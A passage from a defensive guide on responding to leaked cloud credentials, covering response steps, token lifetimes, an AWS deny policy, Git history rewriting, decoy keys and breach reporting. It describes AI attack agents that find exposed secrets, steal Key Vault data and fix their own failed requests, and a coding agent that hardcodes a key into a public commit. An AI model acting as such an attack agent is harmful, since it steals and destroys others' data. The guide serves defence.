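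According to a GitGuardian article for Help Net Security, the agent found a leaked application secret in public code, logged in as that application, and began copying data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud service for storing keys and passwords. When a batch of its requests failed for a technical reason, the agent corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

GitGuardian says the case was part of a campaign built on ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributes it only to agentic software in general. This difference hardly matters to the owner of a key. It matters more that five minutes is one observed case and not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. The five minutes are also counted from when the agent began searching, not from when someone published the secret. The case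 therefore shows how little time may remain once an attacker starts looking, but not how soon after a commit an attack will come.

Attackers may also destroy data. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder who used a stolen application login to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. The intruder deleted most of the targeted accounts, although locks and deletion protection blocked some attempts. The intruder also collected storage keys, which can outlast the login used to get them.

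Owners are generally slow to revoke exposed secrets. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. When it retested secrets leaked in 2022, it found that most still worked at least three years later. Some of these probably give access to nothing valuable, so the retest doesn't measure how many owners are in danger. But an agent can search old commits as easily as new ones, and a key that has been public for years without causing harm may still be misused.

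Microsoft may have suffered a second attack because it didn't replace stolen credentials. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* cites researchers who say someone stole secrets from Microsoft's GitHub automation in May 2026 and used them to publish malicious Python packages. The packages soon disappeared from the registry, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets. The researchers say the same attacker used those secrets about a month later to compromise 73 Microsoft repositories. Microsoft confirmed only that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content.

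### The order of the response

After a serious exposure, the developer should work through these steps in order.

1. Stop the agent. It might copy the secret again, or read the replacement.
2. Preserve the logs. Copy the session transcript and the service's access records to a place the agent can't change. Don't delete a container or hosted session until this is done.
3. Revoke or rotate the credential.
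4. End any sessions that someone may have started with it.
5. Look for new keys, accounts or permissions that it could have created.
6. Review what the credential did while it was exposed.
7. Clean up the remaining copies.

Preserving the logs should take a minute or two. If it takes longer and the key is public, the developer should revoke the key first, because the service normally keeps its own records after a key is revoked.

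In step 3, the developer chooses between an outage and a longer exposure. In a planned move, the developer revokes the old key last, but when a key is on a public page, it is usually better to revoke it first and let the shop fail for a while. GitGuardian advises teams to find out which applications depend on a credential before they rotate it, and listing them in advance saves time during an emergency. Practising with a harmless key shows how long the steps take.

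Step 5 comes before the full review because an attacker with a second key can keep using it while the developer reads logs. In one intrusion, Microsoft (2026) found that the attacker had tried to add credentials to an application to keep access without the stolen user accounts, but lacked the necessary permissions. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* reports another case in which attackers added credentials to an application and then gave that application the highest administrator role.

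The search has to cover everything the stolen credential could open. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case at the security company Barracuda that began with an unused cloud key. The attacker moved through other systems and tokens and compromised about 10 cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone noticed. Replacing only the first key would have left the attacker with the other tokens and accounts.

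The review in step 6 can be difficult because someone using the exposed secret logs in with valid credentials. Alarms that count failed passwords don't go off, so the developer has to look for unfamiliar network addresses, activity at odd hours and unusually large downloads. Sometimes the necessary records don't exist. Microsoft's incident responders say that Key Vault intrusions are much harder to investigate without proper logging, and many cloud storage services don't record individual file downloads unless the customer turns this on.

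### Access that outlasts revocation

Cancelling a credential may not end the access that a thief has already obtained with it. Many services issue signed tokens that contain an expiry time. A server that receives one checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the service that issued the token. This is fast, but the server will accept the token until it expires, even if the owner has cancelled the credential used to obtain it.

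According to Redfox Security, access tokens in Microsoft's login system typically last 60 to 90 minutes, and the refresh tokens that produce new ones last days or weeks. Suppose a thief uses a stolen refresh token to get a 90-minute access token at 10:19, and the owner revokes the refresh token at 10:20. The thief can't get another access token, but the existing one may work until 11:49. In the exposure-window formula, the window closes only when the last token made from the stolen credential stops working.

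The owner can shorten this delay if the receiving server keeps a list of cancelled tokens or checks with the issuer. Replacing the key that signs the tokens also works once every server stops trusting the old key, but it logs out all genuine users too.

Temporary cloud credentials have a similar problem. A thief can exchange a permanent key for a temporary session, and disabling the key may leave that session running. Amazon's cloud checks permissions on every request, however, so a new policy can block a session that already exists. The following policy refuses every request from a session issued before 10:26 on 7 December 2026:

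```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-07T10:26:00Z"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The owner has to disable the permanent key first, then set the policy's cutoff to a time after the key stopped working. Otherwise the thief could start a new session that the policy doesn't cover. The policy also has to apply to the user or role whose permissions the session uses. It ends that identity's legitimate sessions too, so the programs using them have to log in again.

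### Why cleaning Git history comes last

Many people respond to a published key by deleting it from the file and committing the change, but the key remains in the earlier commit. According to Infobae, GitHub's documentation advises users to replace an exposed credential immediately. Removing the credential from the history can be part of the clean-up, but only invalidating it stops others from using it.

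Removing the key from the history takes more work than deleting a line. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and the identifier of the commit before it. Changing one old commit therefore changes the identifier of every later one. The developer has to rewrite the history with a tool such as `git filter-repo`, replace the version on GitHub, and ask everyone else to make a new clone, because a colleague who pushes from an old one can bring the key back.

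Even a careful rewrite doesn't reach every copy.

- Clones are on other people's computers, where the developer can't change them.
- Forks are separate repositories, so they keep the old commits.
- GitHub may still show an old commit through a pull request or a saved page until its staff remove it.
- Search engines, archives and secret scanners may have made their own copies.

The code of ARTEX is an example of how published material persists. Its developer made the repository unavailable on 8 October 2026, after reports of attacks. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, it had more than 12,000 forks by then, and the FBI says that copies are still available. A key is even easier to keep than a program because it is much smaller.

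If the developer rewrites the repository's history before revoking the key, the key keeps working during the rewrite. The rewrite may also destroy evidence, such as the commit that shows when the key became public. Once the key is revoked, a rewrite may not be worth the disruption. Rewriting matters more if the commit also contains customers' addresses or an encryption key, because revocation can't protect those, and removing them at least means fewer people will find them.

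The developer should also delete the copies on the laptop, including those in transcripts, saved permission rules and shell history. GitHub's scanner searches a repository's whole history and every branch, as well as comments and pull requests, so it may find copies the developer has forgotten. It is free for public repositories.

### Alarms from decoy credentials

A decoy credential can warn the owner of a theft that nobody noticed. The decoys for testing file access contained only a marker, but a decoy that triggers an alarm must be a key that a service recognises. The owner creates a key for an account with no permissions, leaves it where a thief would look, and sets the service to send a message whenever someone tries the key. No legitimate program uses it, so an alarm nearly always deserves attention.

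Each location that holds secrets should have its own decoy, so that the owner can tell from the alarm which location the thief searched. The owner should then treat every real secret stored there as stolen, and deal first with the one that grants the most access.

Current attack agents may be easy to catch with decoys. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that they interact with almost everything they find, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The agency warns that this may change as people build stealthier agents. @IT, summarizing Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), reports that decoys and similar traps reduced attack traffic and detected attacks accurately. The summary gives no figures, and Microsoft sells a decoy product.

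Amazon uses fake services as decoys. Black Engineer reports that in October and early November 2026, some of these decoys imitated language model interfaces, and attackers' agents sent them requests containing records of the attackers' campaigns. In the largest campaign, attackers stole access to AI models and used the models to search for more credentials. An agent's login to its model is therefore worth stealing even if it gives access to nothing else.

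A decoy credential raises an alarm only if someone uses it. The lack of an alarm is therefore poor evidence that nothing has leaked, although an alarm is good evidence of a theft. In GitGuardian's ARTEX test, the model declined to use the credentials that the agent found, so an alarm on them would not have gone off. Nor would one go off for a secret that reaches only a model provider or a shared log. A thief may also recognise the decoy, or try the real key first and finish before using the fake one.

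### The web shop's storage key, minute by minute

Suppose the web shop's developer had put off revoking the cloud storage key and left it in the agent's `.env` file. On Monday 7 December, the agent writes a test for invoice uploads and puts the key directly in the code. The timer uploads the commit to the shop's public repository at 10:00.

In a hypothetical timeline, an attacker's agent finds the key at 10:06. By 10:11 it is downloading invoices, and at 10:12 it exchanges the key for a temporary session that lasts 12 hours. The developer reads an alert from GitHub at 10:20. The five minutes from discovery to download are similar to the pace of the Microsoft case.

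| Time | Step | What it stops | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:21 | Stop the agent and the upload timer, and save the transcript | Further commits containing the key | The public commit |
| 10:23 | Disable the key | New requests signed with the key, including the live shop's | The attacker's temporary session |
| 10:26 | Deny all sessions issued before 10:26 | The attacker's session | The downloads since 10:11 |
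| 10:35 | Check for new keys, changed permissions and altered files | Any access the attacker prepared for later | Harm to customers who opened an altered file |
| 10:45 | Give the live shop a new, narrower credential | The shop's outage | 22 minutes of failed uploads |
| 11:30 | Finish reviewing the access records and restore deleted files | Continued loss of files for which a backup exists | The theft of the invoices |
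| 14:00 | Remove the key from the Git history | New readers finding it in the main repository | Copies in forks, clones and archives |

The attacker had 15 minutes to download files. At 100 megabits per second, that is enough time to download about 11 gigabytes, or more than 100,000 invoices of 100 kilobytes each. The attacker could therefore copy all of a small shop's invoices even though the developer acted within six minutes of reading the alert. A key with narrower permissions would have protected more invoices than a faster response.

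Without the policy at 10:26, the attacker could have kept using the session until 22:12 to delete or replace files. The developer could have repaired most such damage if they had already turned on deletion protection and kept old file versions.

The developer should tell the cloud provider about the leak, because the provider may be able to identify other sessions and help with fraudulent charges. The developer should also warn everyone who works on the repository before rewriting its history, so that they don't push from an old clone. If the developer runs the shop for someone else, they should tell the owner immediately, since the legal duties usually fall on the business.

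Those duties arise because the invoices contain customers' names and addresses. Under EU and UK data protection law, a business must report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the developer confirms the downloads at 11:30 on Monday, the report is due by 11:30 on Thursday. Without download records, the developer can't rule out that the attacker took every invoice, and they should say so in the report.

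If the risk to customers is high, the business must also tell them without undue delay. The message should name the data involved and explain what a thief might do with it. For instance, someone with a real invoice could send the customer a convincing request to pay it again into a different account.
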